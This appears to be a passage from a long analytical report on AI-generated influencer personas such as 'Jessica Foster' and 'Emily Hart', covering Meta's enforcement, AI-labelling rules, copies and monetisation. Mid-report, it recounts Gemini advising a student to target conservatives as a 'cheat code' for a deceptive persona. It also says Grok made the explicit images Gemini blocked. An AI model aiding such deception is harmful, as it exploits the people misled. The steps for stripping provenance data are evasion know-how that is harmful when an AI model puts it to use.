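In Meta's first recorded response, before 13 March, a spokesperson told Silverman that the company would review the ten accounts he had sent. Nine were still online when his newsletter appeared. Meta did not answer the Post before its article was published. *AI-Generated 'MAGA Soldier' Gains 1 Million Followers Before Being Exposed*, from the Cypriot outlet Politis, reports that Meta then confirmed Instagram had removed Foster's account for violating the platform's policies. La Sicilia gives the same reason.

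Both reports are second-hand, and neither quotes a spokesperson or names a rule. Both rely heavily on the Post, so they may share a later version of its article as their source. Meta does not seem to have issued a fuller statement about Foster.

La Sicilia goes further, saying that the violation concerned "deceptive and inauthentic behaviors" overall, which is apparently the paper's own interpretation. La Sicilia mentions coordinated inauthentic behaviour as one example of what Meta removes, but that term covers several accounts working together while misleading people about who runs them, and nobody has shown that Foster's account worked with others.

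Meta has given more specific reasons for removing other accounts. Indicator's *This network of AI thirst traps repeatedly promoted a gambling website* describes 23 Instagram accounts of AI-generated women wearing the logo of the betting site 1win. The accounts had more than two million followers in total. Instagram removed 21 of them, and a spokesperson said they had broken the Authentic Identity Representation policy, which forbids misrepresenting one's identity to mislead others. The same policy could easily apply to Foster, but Meta has not said that it did.

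So the public does not know what Meta objected to. It could have been the invented identity, the missing AI label, the fake pictures of real politicians, the link to a paid adult site or some combination of these. The reason matters to operators of similar accounts, who could quickly add a missing label but would lose their business if Meta banned posing as a real soldier. Meta also has not said whether it acted against the operator as well as the profile.

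The timing is also unexplained. Meta removed the account at least six days after learning of it. La Sicilia suggests that media pressure played a part, which is consistent with the removal coming a day after the warship picture and within days of the Post's questions. The timing is equally consistent with an ordinary review that began when Silverman sent his list and happened to end that Thursday.

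Indicator's list of what its reporting has led to makes the second possibility more plausible. Indicator reports there that Meta removed 14 accounts of undisclosed AI-generated influencers who had posted fake pictures with celebrities. It does not name them, but it says they had more than three million followers in total. The personas in Indicator's first article had about a million between them, and the ten in its second had nearly three million, including Foster's million. Without her, the two groups had slightly under three million, so she was probably among the 14, though the figures are rounded and follower counts change.

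Platforms often remove such accounts after a journalist asks about them. PolitiFact contacted Meta, YouTube and TikTok about 11 accounts that posted AI-generated videos of service members, and all 11 were unavailable by 15 April. Such cases may exaggerate the influence of the press, because the news rarely covers profiles that platforms find and delete themselves. In Foster's case, though, the journalists' role is documented, and there is no sign that Instagram had noticed the problem before Silverman wrote to it.

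### The copies

NDTV reported in March that other accounts using the same pictures had soon replaced the deleted one, but it didn't name or count them. It is not known whether the original operator ran any of them or whether they belonged to strangers who had saved the pictures.

The best-documented copy appeared more than seven months later. On 1 November 2026, two days before the midterm elections, an X account in the name of "Anna Blackwell" posted a picture of a blonde woman in Army uniform among Trump's entourage. The caption mentioned the honour of standing beside him, as well as strong women and strong leadership. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) examined the account the next day. Its username was @Annablackwe11, with two 1s in place of the last two letters, and its bio read "LOvE to be a military".

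X displays some information about each account that the user does not write. Blackwell's page showed that the account was created in July 2026 and had changed its username seven times since then, an average of at least once every 18 days. It listed the account as based in Nigeria and connected through a Nigerian app store. The name changes suggest that the operator had tried other identities before Blackwell or was adapting an account acquired for the purpose. Software that disguises a user's location can make X show the wrong country, but the app store is a separate indication that also points to Nigeria.

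Lead Stories then ran the picture through Google's image search and found it in news articles, many of them about Jessica Foster. The fact-checkers concluded that Blackwell appeared to be based on Foster and to reuse some of her pictures. In one heading they go further and write that Blackwell "is" Foster, which is true of the woman in the pictures but does not mean that one person ran both accounts. Anyone could have copied the images, so the Nigerian location is not reliable evidence of who created Foster.

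The picture had familiar faults. The outfit resembled the Army Green Service Uniform, which has a knee-length skirt and low brown pumps, but the skirt was well above the knee and the shoes were high-heeled black pumps. Two apparent Secret Service agents looked almost identical and had rifles and bulletproof vests but no visible earpieces. If the image came from Foster's Instagram page, as the search results suggest, it was at least seven months old, so its faults don't show what AI could draw in November 2026.

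### Why the pictures outlived the account

When Instagram deletes a profile, it stops showing the files on that page, but it has no control over copies that a million followers may have saved as screenshots, reposted elsewhere or sent to friends. News organisations had also published the pictures while explaining that they were fake, so Google could find the Blackwell image in articles long after the Instagram page had gone. This coverage kept the pictures in circulation, but it also made the copy easy to identify.

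A platform can try to block repeat uploads. The usual method is a perceptual hash, a short code calculated from a picture's overall pattern of light and dark. In outline it works like this:

1. The software shrinks the removed picture and reduces it to a fixed number of bits, 256 in the case of PDQ, a method that Meta has published.
2. It does the same to every new upload.
3. It counts the positions at which the two codes differ, and treats the pictures as the same if the count is below a threshold, typically around 30.

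Resizing or recompressing a picture changes only a few bits, so it still matches. Heavy cropping or mirroring can change enough bits to prevent a match. It is unknown whether Meta added Foster's pictures to any such list, and a list used by Instagram would not have stopped a post on X unless X used it too.

Even a perfect list would stop only old pictures. Anyone with one clear picture of Foster can give it to a model that accepts reference images and make new ones, each with a new code that matches nothing on any list. The original operator presumably still has the files, but a stranger with a screenshot has nearly as much to work with.

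Nobody is well placed to complain about the copies either. Debbie Nederlof could show that the "Luna" account used her face, but Foster's face is not a real person's. The original operator has the most to lose from a copy, but would have to come forward to object.

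## Instagram's rules on AI-generated profiles

Meta has not said which rule Jessica Foster's account broke. In March 2026 Instagram had no general ban on AI-generated people, and the agency behind Aitana López ran her account openly. The rules relevant to Foster's account covered AI labels, false identities and links to sexual material.

### Videos needed a label and photos did not

Meta's *Misinformation* policy requires users to disclose digitally created or altered "photorealistic video or realistic-sounding audio". The post then carries an "AI info" label. According to Meta's help page, updated around February 2026, the requirement "does not apply to images". The page's examples of posts that need no label include a picture of a person riding a bull.

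Foster's operator therefore had to label some posts but not others. The first post and the "Best job in the world" clip in February were both videos. Press coverage does not seem to mention a label on either, so the operator probably broke the rule at least twice. But some of the most misleading posts, including the one of Foster holding Nicolás Maduro, were still pictures, which did not need a label.

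Instagram is unlikely to have removed the whole account over missing labels. *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026), a decision by the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation, reports Meta's statement that it imposes penalties only after repeated failures to label, and only when a case reaches its internal specialists. Meta may then show the user's posts to fewer people or temporarily suspend some account features.

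Meta also has a stronger "High Risk" label, which does cover still pictures. It is for realistic material that could seriously deceive the public on an important matter, and a "High Risk AI" version is used when there are reliable signs of AI. Foster's posts tied to the war with Iran, which showed her on a tarmac with Trump and on a warship in the Strait of Hormuz, are the best candidates. Both scenes were false, but they misled people mainly about Foster rather than the course of the fighting. Only Meta's policy staff can apply the label, after a human review. It doesn't reduce a post's reach, although people who try to share the post may see a warning.

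Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end independent fact-checking of American posts, though some coverage assumed the programme was still running there. In its place, Community Notes let American users add context to misleading posts. Fact-checkers still rate posts outside the United States, and a "false" rating can reduce a post's distribution.

The old programme might not have caught Foster anyway. In the case the Oversight Board reviewed, Meta's software sent a fake war video to fact-checkers on the day it appeared, but none of them rated it. Meta told the Board that it flags more material than fact-checkers can review.

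### How an AI picture reaches the feed without a label

Instagram can add "AI info" by itself when a file contains provenance data that its software recognises. Some image generators write a short entry in the file's metadata to record that AI made the picture. Others use Content Credentials, a more detailed record designed by an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA. A picture can get past this system as follows:

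1. The operator generates the picture. Not all AI tools write provenance data, and if the chosen tool doesn't, Instagram has nothing to read.
2. If the file does contain the data, the operator can remove it. Taking a screenshot is enough, because that creates a new file without the old file's history.
3. The operator uploads the picture, and Instagram's software looks for signals that it knows. If it finds one showing that AI created the picture, it puts "AI info" on the post. If the signal shows only that AI modified the picture, viewers have to open the post's menu to learn about it.
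4. If the software finds nothing, the post goes out without a label. The operator may add one but does not have to, because the post is a picture.

The Oversight Board found that Meta could attach the label automatically only to still images, so a video's label depended on the person who uploaded it. Instagram required users to disclose AI videos, which it could not detect, but not AI pictures, some of which it could. An operator who wants followers to believe that a soldier is real has an obvious reason not to disclose that she is AI-generated.

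Nobody outside Meta and the operation behind the account knows whether Foster's pictures contained provenance data when they reached Instagram. If they did, Instagram should have labelled them, and the failure was Meta's. If the operator had removed the data or used a tool that never added any, Instagram's labelling system missed the pictures even though it worked as designed.

### What the audits found

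Indicator, the publication that later sent Meta the list naming Foster, tested the labels while such accounts were growing. For its first audit, in autumn 2025, it published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169, or 33 percent.

Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026, the month Foster's account was removed. A reporter made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms. Indicator called the results "inconsistent and often underwhelming", and even LinkedIn and Pinterest, which did best, had gaps.

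Platforms do not all read the same data, which is part of the problem. IPTC, the press industry body that maintains a widely used standard for photo metadata, looked at the March results and found that Instagram recognised some pictures from Meta's own generator as AI-made. LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, although the files contained the standard entry for AI-made images. Google's and OpenAI's tools use C2PA data instead. A Washington Post test, described in the AI Incident Database, found that none of the platforms it tried kept the Content Credentials on an AI-generated video. Only YouTube told viewers anything, in a description they had to click to see.

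The 33 percent figure combines results from five platforms, and Indicator chose the tools and the posts, so it is not an estimate of how many AI posts on Instagram have labels. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) counted more than 330 million labelled items that people saw on Instagram in 29 days of October 2024. It did not estimate how many AI-made items had no label, so the count does not show what share were labelled. The audits are better evidence of how likely Instagram is to label an account like Foster's, because Indicator knew that all its posts should have had a label.

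### Pretending to be a real person

Foster's account most clearly broke the rule on false identity, which Meta also cited against the accounts that advertised 1win. Meta's *Authentic Identity Representation* allows the company to disable an Instagram account for false identity. The signs Meta considers include misleading bio details, a misleading location and repeated changes of name or age.

Instagram allows accounts for invented characters, so Foster's account broke the policy by presenting her as a living person, not because she was fictional. The same policy restricts accounts that represent a "fictional character" only on Facebook, where people must use the name they go by in everyday life. The separate ban on impersonation fits less well, because it covers users who pose as another person or entity, and Foster's operator had not copied a known soldier. The pictures used Trump's likeness,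 but the account never claimed to be his.

Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* covers only networks of fake accounts, and it is unknown whether Foster's operator ran one.

Meta's *Account Integrity*, in the version that applied on 13 March, six days before the removal, lists grounds for closing an account that include persistent violations and activity that shows "a clear violating purpose". Foster's million followers and paid page rested on a false identity, which could plausibly meet the second test. Meta may also close accounts that belong to someone whose earlier account it disabled. It could take down the copies that appeared after the removal for that reason alone if it could link them to Foster's original operator.

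Ordinary violations lead to a ban more slowly. As the Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) explains, Meta gives accounts "strikes", which expire after a year. The first strike usually brings a warning. An Instagram account with more strikes may lose the ability to broadcast live or drop out of recommendations, and Meta disables it once its strikes reach a threshold. It is not known whether Foster's account had any strikes.

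### The link to OnlyFans

Whether the paid link broke Instagram's rules is harder to determine, because Meta changed the wording. Meta's *Adult Sexual Solicitation and Sexually Explicit Language*, in the version that applied in August 2026, bans links to "pornographic websites". It allows links to "adult subscription websites", but Meta shows posts containing them only to adults. That wording permitted a link to OnlyFans or Fanvue, and would also have allowed the post about Foster's "body count" for adult viewers, as a discussion of sexual experience.

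An apparently older text from Meta was stricter. It banned links to external pornographic sites and did not mention subscription sites. It also banned indirect solicitation, which meant sharing contact details alongside something sexually suggestive, such as a pose or a fetish scenario. A bio with a hand pointing to a page of foot pictures might well have counted as indirect solicitation. Meta's advertising rules appear to have had a separate category for subscription sites by early March 2026, which suggests that the permissive wording was already in use. If so, Instagram's rules probably allowed the link for most or all of the time it was up. The operator's captions and private messages could still have broken the ban on offering sexual material, but the messages are not public.

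The false identity fits the published facts better than the other possible grounds, and it can justify disabling an account that has no history of strikes. Meta also used that ground against one of the people behind the page with the fake war video.

### What the Oversight Board asked Meta to change

That page claimed to be a news source and had 161,000 followers. On 15 June 2025, two days into a war between Israel and Iran, a user in the Philippines posted an AI-generated video on it showing ruined buildings in the Israeli city of Haifa. The video received more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it, but no Meta employee looked at it. Meta defended leaving the video unlabelled even after the Oversight Board took up the case. The company investigated only when the Board asked about the people running the page. It then disabled three accounts, which also removed the page. The page had been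 eligible to earn money through Stars, Facebook's tipping programme.

Foster's account also stayed up until outsiders asked Meta about it. The Board concluded that the company should have enforced its rules on accounts earlier, instead of relying on labels and fact-checks for individual posts.

Its decision, which Tom's Guide's *Oversight Board slams Meta's 'inadequate' deepfake rules* had covered by late March 2026, contains seven recommendations. Meta should:

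- write a separate set of rules for AI-generated content;
- explain the penalties for failing to disclose it;
- show Content Credentials to users whenever a file has them;
- invest in better tools for detecting AI images, audio and video;
- add provenance data and invisible watermarks to everything its own AI tools make;
- apply the High Risk labels far more often;
- stop depending on outside partners to spot misinformation that could lead to violence.

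Better detection would have helped most with Foster, provided the tools examined the picture as well as the file's metadata. Watermarks on Meta's own output would have helped only if her operator used Meta's generator. More High Risk labels might have covered a few of the war pictures, but not a video of a woman under a flag asking for hearts. Some members of the Board also wanted Meta to reduce the reach of posts with High Risk labels. The full Board did not adopt this proposal and stressed that misleading people is not by itself enough reason to restrict speech.

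### From a voluntary label to reduced reach

In May 2026, Instagram introduced an "AI creator" label for accounts that mostly post AI-generated material. According to MediaPost's *Instagram Unveils New 'AI Creator' Account Label*, the label appeared in the bio and beside posts, and it did not affect how Instagram recommended them. The label was optional, and an operator like Foster's had no reason to use it.

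In June, Hill (2026) reported in *TikTok And Instagram Nix AI-Influencers That Cosplay Black Women* that TikTok and Instagram were taking steps to remove AI-generated influencers that appeared to use Black women's content without their consent. Those cases are closer to the older accounts built on stolen photographs than to Foster's, because they involve real women who can complain.

On 31 August, Instagram announced a rule on its blog for creators that directly fits Foster's profile. It renamed the label to "AI-generated profile" and introduced a penalty for omitting it. The label applies when the person featured on a profile "was generated or substantially created with AI", as quoted by Net Influencer. If Instagram detects an unlabelled profile, it notifies the owner and may stop recommending the profile in places such as the Reels short-video feed and the Explore page. The owner can make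 the profile eligible for recommendation again by adding the label or by appealing. Instagram does not penalise profiles that carry the label from the start.

Instagram attributed the rule to complaints from users, who "don't like seeing a profile that seems human" and learning later that it isn't, according to the announcement quoted in PYMNTS's *Instagram Looks to Limit AI-Created Accounts Posing as Human*. MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label* mentions two investigations from that summer, one by Wired into AI-generated men who promoted a gay dating app and one by the New York Times into hundreds of invented wellness experts who promoted supplements. The rule exempts real people who use AI in their work and, as TechSpot complains, the many accounts that publish AI content all day without presenting a central human character.

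Foster's profile would have fallen under the new rule, since the woman it featured did not exist and the operator had not labelled her as AI-generated. If Instagram had noticed early and stopped recommending the account, that would probably have prevented most of its growth. At its average pace of about 9,600 new followers a day, the account would have had roughly 290,000 followers if Instagram had restricted it on day 30, and 960,000 if it had done so on day 100.

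The published quotations from the announcement don't cover how Instagram detects these profiles. If it relies on provenance data, an operator can evade detection with screenshots. Users were calling Foster AI in the comments on her posts, so Instagram had plenty of evidence if it also uses reports and comments.

The new penalty is also milder than what happened in March. A restricted profile stays online, its followers can still see it, and its link to a paid site still works. Foster's operator could have added the label and kept full recommendations. Some followers would have left and others would not have cared, as with López. But once the profile was labelled, the operator could hardly have kept presenting it as fact that Foster was on a warship.

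### The cost of wrongful bans

Foster's account stayed online for sixteen weeks despite obvious mistakes in its pictures, which is a good argument for stricter enforcement. People whose accounts Meta closed by mistake argue against it.

*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes Camille Hanson, who runs an English-teaching business from Portugal with her husband. In March 2026, the month Foster's account disappeared, Meta flagged the couple's Facebook and Instagram accounts for deletion, citing its rules on fraud and deception. They had nearly a million followers, about as many as Foster. Meta rejected their appeal a week later and told them they could not ask for another review. Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took them over.

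More than 60,000 users have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals. The Oversight Board received over 750 public comments on its first case about a permanent ban, most of them from users who did not understand why they had lost their accounts or thought the reason was wrong.

Petitions and comments show that the problem is widespread, but not how often Meta is wrong, because people whose bans were justified may complain too. A Meta spokesman said that the company's new AI moderation tools make 13 percent fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10 percent more violations, and that older tools were responsible for the five bans the New York Times had asked about. Without the staff's error rate, this comparison doesn't show how common wrongful bans are either.

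Even an accurate detector makes many mistakes when it searches for something rare. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 1,000 profiles in a million are undisclosed AI personas, and that the software catches 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of real people. The result is

- 1,000 × 0.90 = 900 AI personas flagged
- 999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990 real people flagged

so only about 8 percent of the flagged profiles are AI. If the software wrongly flags one real person in a thousand instead, the share rises to about 47 percent, which still means more errors than correct decisions.

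This favours a penalty that Meta can easily reverse, like the one Instagram chose in August. The operator of an AI persona can recover the lost reach by adding the label, but a real woman whom the software misclassifies as an AI persona can't truthfully do that. She can only appeal, and the Hansons' experience suggests that an appeal may achieve little if no person reads it.

Meta could have a person review accounts as large as Foster's before imposing any penalty. Few accounts gain a million followers in four months, so this would add little work.

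## Emily Hart, a similar account whose maker explained how he ran it

Jessica Foster's operator never spoke publicly, but the operator of a smaller account did. Early in 2026, a 22-year-old medical student in northern India ran Emily Hart, an AI persona he presented on Instagram as a blonde, pro-Trump nurse in New York. He uses the pseudonym Sam because he fears the story could damage his career and his chances of emigrating. Ej Dickson wrote about him in Wired on 21 April 2026. Sam then told the story himself in *The Emily Hart Saga, Part 1*, an episode of the podcast *Close All Tabs* that KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, released on 12 August.

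Much of the story, including the earnings, the working hours and most of the audience figures, depends on Sam's word. But Dickson had a transcript of Sam's exchange with Google's Gemini chatbot, and a Facebook page for Hart was still online when Dickson's article appeared.

### The soldier he wanted to copy

Sam wanted money for travel, protein powder and a possible move to the United States. He told KQED that the part-time jobs open to Indian students paid about a dollar an hour, so working four hours a day would bring in barely $100 a month. He had already tried tutoring, online fitness coaching, selling study notes for the American medical licensing exam and making AI videos of the game Roblox for YouTube.

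Then he came across a woman on Instagram who had a huge audience even though he could tell she was AI-generated. He described her as "a blonde military girl that uploads pictures with Donald Trump" and wanted to make something similar.

The soldier was probably Jessica Foster, but neither Sam nor KQED names her. The timing is plausible. Foster's account was posting from November 2025, according to The Daily Beast, and Sam started Hart's in January, after at least one failed attempt with another persona, so he must have seen the soldier by then. It is less clear whether Foster had appeared with Trump by that point, because The Daily Beast's count of at least six meetings covers only 2026. Sam also remembered the soldier having "thousands of followers", which would fit Foster's account in its early weeks, but also many others.

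If it was Foster, her account had at least one imitator about two months before the English-language press noticed her. In the story that The Philadelphia Inquirer carried, Joan Donovan, the Boston University researcher, said such accounts were growing in number partly because AI makes an invented woman easy to create and alter, and partly because there are obvious ways to earn money from her. Sam could see the soldier's pictures and the size of her audience, and he already used Gemini, so he didn't need to know how her operator worked.

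### Gemini's advice

He first tried to make an Indian version of the soldier, and he told KQED that it failed for two reasons. Nano Banana Pro, Google's image generator, produced Indian women who looked fake, which he blamed on training data dominated by American culture. He also concluded that Indian men don't spend money on such accounts as readily as American men, who are used to tipping. *How an Indian med student made MAGA dream girl Emily Hart* (2026), a summary of the Wired article by the Indian news site ThePrint, mentions only generic pictures of attractive women that drew little interest. KQED and ThePrint may be describing the same attempt.

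Sam asked Gemini what to do. Its advice included giving the woman a personality, since followers who felt a connection to her would be more likely to buy something. Gemini also supplied the name Emily Hart.

In the transcript that Sam gave Wired, Gemini recommended targeting a "MAGA/conservative niche" and called it a "cheat code". The stated reason was that the conservative audience, especially older American men, "often has higher disposable income and is more loyal". A Gemini spokesperson responded that the chatbot is designed to give neutral answers that don't favour any political viewpoint.

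Google's answer doesn't contradict the transcript, because Gemini's reply was marketing advice, and a marketing consultant can recommend selling to conservatives without agreeing with them. ThePrint quotes the reply but not the question, and a chatbot's answer depends heavily on what the user asks. Gemini's reply would be much less surprising if Sam had asked which political group would spend the most on a blonde model than if he had asked only for ways to get more followers.

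ThePrint and KQED also differ on when Hart became political. In ThePrint's version, Gemini suggested the niche after Sam's generic pictures had failed, and he created Hart to fill it. In KQED's version, Hart began as a fairly generic nurse, and her first four or five messages came from pro-Trump men in their sixties and seventies. According to Dickson, Gemini then recommended making her a MAGA supporter. Gemini has a smaller role in KQED's version, since Sam would already have known who was interested.

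Sam created Hart's looks by feeding a picture of the actress Sydney Sweeney into a custom AI tool, according to posts by Dickson that ThePrint describes. The Daily Beast's *Scammer Dupes ‘Dumb’ MAGA Men With AI Model* adds Jennifer Lawrence as a second inspiration. Hart was an invented person based partly on real women, though Sam borrowed from them much less directly than the operators who posted a Danish influencer's selfies as "Eva".

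### A nurse who liked beer and ice fishing

Hart supposedly came from Buffalo and worked in New York City. Her reported age varies from 20 to 24. Sam posted pictures of her drinking beer, ice fishing, firing a gun at a shooting range and posing in an American flag bikini. The captions opposed abortion, demanded the deportation of all "illegals" and mocked liberals. He told KQED that he believed none of it. He had studied how Trump supporters talk online and found that the most divisive captions got the most engagement. Criticism from liberals also helped. He described the strategy to Wired as "rage bait", the same practice that made Erica Marsh famous.

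Hart often wore a red MAGA cap. Sam said that the cap and a pair of sunglasses hid the mistakes the image generator made with her hair and eyes. She wore the sunglasses indoors and even at night. Sam mostly avoided video because it was less convincing.

Some of Sam's reels, Instagram's short videos, exploited the way the platform ranks posts. They showed Hart in ordinary clothes, with a swimsuit picture of her flashing past too quickly to see properly. Viewers replayed the clip to catch it, some five or six times. The replays counted as engagement, so Instagram showed the reels to more people. Sam said these reels got between 10,000 and 50,000 views, compared with 200 or 300 for his ordinary ones.

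Dickson became suspicious of Hart because she thought it unlikely that such an outspoken conservative would choose to study and live in New York City. KQED host Morgan Sung pointed out that nobody goes ice fishing in a bikini. These clues are weaker than the ones that exposed Foster, because a real woman could live in New York or pose on the ice for a photograph. Hart's claims, such as being tired after a long shift at Bellevue, a large New York hospital, also gave journalists less to check than Foster's claims to have met presidents.

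Sam's own worst mistake was setting the location on Hart's Facebook profile to New Delhi. A man who noticed asked whether she had been to India, told her it was unsafe for women and made racist remarks. He apparently didn't realize he might be writing to an Indian. Sam said he enjoyed fooling people like that, at least at first.

### How large the account became

Sam told KQED that Hart took three weeks to reach 1,000 followers, and that a week later she had 14,000 or 15,000 followers and 20 million views. ThePrint's figure of more than 10,000 followers within a month is consistent with his account, and both counts are far below Foster's million.

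BroBible's *Female MAGA Influencer Revealed To Be Male Med Student Using AI* says that Sam "racked up millions of followers", which overstates the number at least a hundredfold. The writer may have confused followers with views. An X user whom ThePrint quotes claimed that the account had only 3,800 followers and a few hundred likes on its posts. But Instagram had removed Hart's profile two months before the Wired article prompted such comments, so the user may have been looking at the surviving Facebook page or a copy.

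Moneywise quotes Sam as telling Wired that every reel got three, five or ten million views, and The Daily Dot quotes a similar statement from Dickson's post. But he told KQED that an ordinary reel got a few hundred views and that the ones people replayed got up to 50,000.

Reaching the total of 20 million views would have taken 400 reels at 50,000 views each, or seven at just under three million each. Making 400 reels is not believable for someone who says he worked an hour a day at most. If the total is right, a handful of reels must have done far better than the figures he gave KQED. The lower numbers most likely describe Hart's first weeks and the higher ones her best week, in which case "every reel" was an exaggeration. No outlet has published Instagram's own statistics for the account.

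### An hour a day

Sam spent 30 to 60 minutes a day making content. He sent Hart's followers to Fanvue, the subscription site that accepts AI-generated models, and sold explicit pictures of her there. Gemini blocks such pictures, so he made them with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. He also sold T-shirts with anti-Democrat slogans, such as "PTSD: Pretty Tired of Stupid Democrats".

Subscribers often tipped $10 or $20 for an answer to a message, and one man sent $50. Sam said he had never seen anyone tip in India. Hart was also getting 100 to 300 messages a day on Instagram, but Sam mostly ignored them. He made sure Fanvue subscribers got replies because they had paid for them, though he could leave the writing to a site feature that generates messages from earlier chats.

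ThePrint puts Sam's income at "a few thousand dollars a month", while KQED says he made a few thousand within days of starting. Mediaite's *Indian Man Made Enough Money for Med School After Tricking ‘Dumb’ Republicans* reports that he boasted of earning enough for medical school. That may be true, since he attends a public university, but he told KQED that his parents were helping with the tuition. The account also had little time to earn money, because he created it in January and Instagram removed it in February. For three weeks of that time, it had no more than 1,000 followers.

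At 30 to 60 minutes a day, Sam would have worked 15 to 30 hours a month. If "a few thousand" means $3,000 a month, he would have earned $100 to $200 an hour, at least a hundred times what he said a student job paid. This doesn't count any time he spent reading messages.

The same assumption shows how much an account like this can depend on a few generous customers. If all the money came through Fanvue, which keeps 20 percent, subscribers must have paid

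$3,000 ÷ 0.8 = $3,750 a month.

If each customer spent $10, that would take 375 customers, or one for every 40 of Hart's 15,000 followers. The earlier estimate for Foster assumed one in a thousand, which would have given Sam 15 customers and $120. If his average customer spent $75, 50 would have been enough. The tips he described make larger payments plausible, and T-shirt sales would reduce the number of customers needed further. Some buyers may also have found Hart through a reel without following her.

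His figure may be too high. If it is roughly right, an operator who answers messages can earn as much from 15,000 followers as one who doesn't could earn from several hundred thousand.

### What the subscribers knew

Hart's Instagram profile had no AI label, but Sam told KQED that he felt uneasy about deceiving people for money. Before those who paid on Fanvue spent too much, he told them that she was "artificially generated". He told them again when they sent extra tips.

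Wired found that few fans cared whether Emily Hart was real, ThePrint reports. Her maker recalled two or three who wrote that they already thought she was AI but loved her reels and would support her because she supported Trump. "Many were like that", he added. Dickson said on the podcast that she doesn't think people care any more whether something online is real or fake.

Sam's evidence can't support a conclusion that broad. He heard from subscribers who stayed and wrote to him, but a man who felt cheated could cancel without telling him why, and the thousands of people who only followed Hart on Instagram never got the explanation. His story does show that some customers would pay for a woman they believed to be artificial, which a count of likes or followers can't establish.

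Dickson suggests Hart's subscribers were paying for agreement as well as sex. She contrasts Hart, whose whole brand was politics, with Brandi Love, a real adult performer who supports Trump but rarely posts about politics. A subscriber could imagine Hart as an attractive young woman who shared all his opinions and took an interest in him. Dickson thinks many subscribers suspended their disbelief for the sake of that connection, as customers of human creators on OnlyFans also do.

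The messages support her reading. Some men asked whether Hart was real or AI, then talked about their day anyway. They told her they were lonely, they hated their wives or had not shared a bed with them for years, or a parent had recently died. Others sent sexual videos of themselves, which Sam found disgusting but could not avoid on the site where he made his money.

Dickson believes these confidences changed his attitude. He had been comfortable taking money from an audience he thought of as stupid, but was much less so once he saw its members as individuals with real problems. She found him thoughtful and thinks he felt guilty, but in the Wired interview he had boasted of making a lot of money while "basically doing nothing." By August he had faced months of public criticism, which may have made him more careful about how he described himself. His remorse could still be genuine, since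 the messages he described would trouble many people.

### Whether it was a scam

Instagram removed Hart's account for "fraudulent" activity, according to ThePrint, citing Wired. The conservative Daily Wire's *Indian Scammer Might Be Behind Your Favorite Hot MAGA Influencer* accuses Sam of "conning" conservative men, and the Daily Beast, which is hostile to Trump, also called him a scammer, as did the headline of Dickson's article. OECD's *AI-Generated Influencer 'Emily Hart' Used to Scam MAGA Supporters* (2026), an entry in the intergovernmental organisation's incident database, says Sam caused "financial and social harm". The summary was written by AI and gives no amount for anyone's losses.

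Sam's defence is that he told the people who paid. Whether that is good enough depends on which payment one considers.

The first subscription is the hardest sale to defend. A man who came from Instagram had seen an unlabelled profile of a nurse, and by Sam's account he learned the truth only after paying. He might have found out sooner if Hart's page carried the AI tag that Fanvue says it puts on such profiles, but the reports don't mention one. People who bought T-shirts received what they paid for. If Sam really did remind people each time they tipped, those who kept tipping knew that the woman was artificial, and it is difficult to say what they were cheated of.

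The private messages involve a deception that Sam's disclosure did not remove. A subscriber who learned that Hart was AI-generated would naturally assume that he was talking to software. Software often did write the replies, but Sam saw what the men sent. He seems to have told them what Hart was but not told them about himself. Some of them might have been happy to describe their marriages to a chatbot but horrified that a student in India was reading. That objection has little to do with money, and it would apply even if Hart had carried an AI label from her first post.

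"Scam" describes how Sam found his customers better than it describes everything he sold them. The case against him would be stronger if subscribers had come forward and said they paid believing Hart was real and never heard otherwise. The published accounts rely on Sam's own description of his dealings with subscribers.

### The liberal persona that failed

After Hart's success, Sam made a second AI woman, aimed at liberals. She had dyed red hair and a nose ring, and she posed with coffee in Bushwick, a fashionable part of Brooklyn. He called her "a complete flop". Commenters dismissed her as AI slop, whereas Hart's admirers asked whether Hart was single. He told Wired that Democrats could tell the content was AI, so they engaged less, and he called the MAGA crowd "super dumb". He was slightly more careful on KQED, saying he didn't want to stereotype but that liberals usually had common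 sense and Trump supporters knew less about technology.

This comparison involves two accounts that differed in much more than their politics. Dickson, who saw both, said the liberal woman was generic and less fully developed than Hart. Sam had spent weeks refining Hart and learning what her audience liked. The reports don't say how long he gave her liberal replacement. Hart had only 1,000 followers after three weeks, so she might have counted as a failure too if he had judged her as quickly as he may have judged the liberal woman.

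The pictures may not have been equally convincing either. Sam relied on Hart's cap to hide the image generator's mistakes with hair. The liberal character couldn't wear a MAGA cap, and any other cap would have covered much of her dyed red hair, her most noticeable feature. Liberals might have recognised her as AI more often simply because she looked more like it.

Age is another possible explanation. The first men to write to Hart were in their sixties and seventies, and Gemini's advice was specifically about older men. A woman drinking coffee in Bushwick would presumably appeal to a younger crowd. If older people are worse at spotting AI pictures, or have more money to spend on them, Sam could have got the same result even if liberals and conservatives of the same age responded alike.

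Symbols may also matter. Dickson thinks the MAGA movement has a stronger visual style online than progressives do, so viewers can tell at once from a single picture whom a blonde woman in a flag bikini supports. A nose ring and a cup of coffee show a woman's politics much less clearly.

Sam's attempts also usually failed. Of at least three personas, only Hart succeeded. His Indian persona had flopped, for reasons unrelated to American politics, and so had his generic pictures, if they were a separate attempt. With so many failures, one more is weak evidence about the people it was meant for.

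A fair test would use many accounts for each side, with equally good pictures and the same number of posts, and would ask viewers whether they thought the woman was real. Sam measured only engagement and money, which are poor substitutes for belief. Some of the Trump-supporting subscribers who wrote to him had worked out that Hart was AI, as the liberals had with the other woman, but they liked Hart and supported her anyway.

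## The 304 pro-Trump accounts with AI-generated faces on TikTok

While Sam was running Emily Hart, unknown operators were producing hundreds of pro-Trump personas on TikTok. Hsu (2026) reported on them for the New York Times that April in *Hundreds of Fake Pro-Trump Avatars Emerge on Social Media*.

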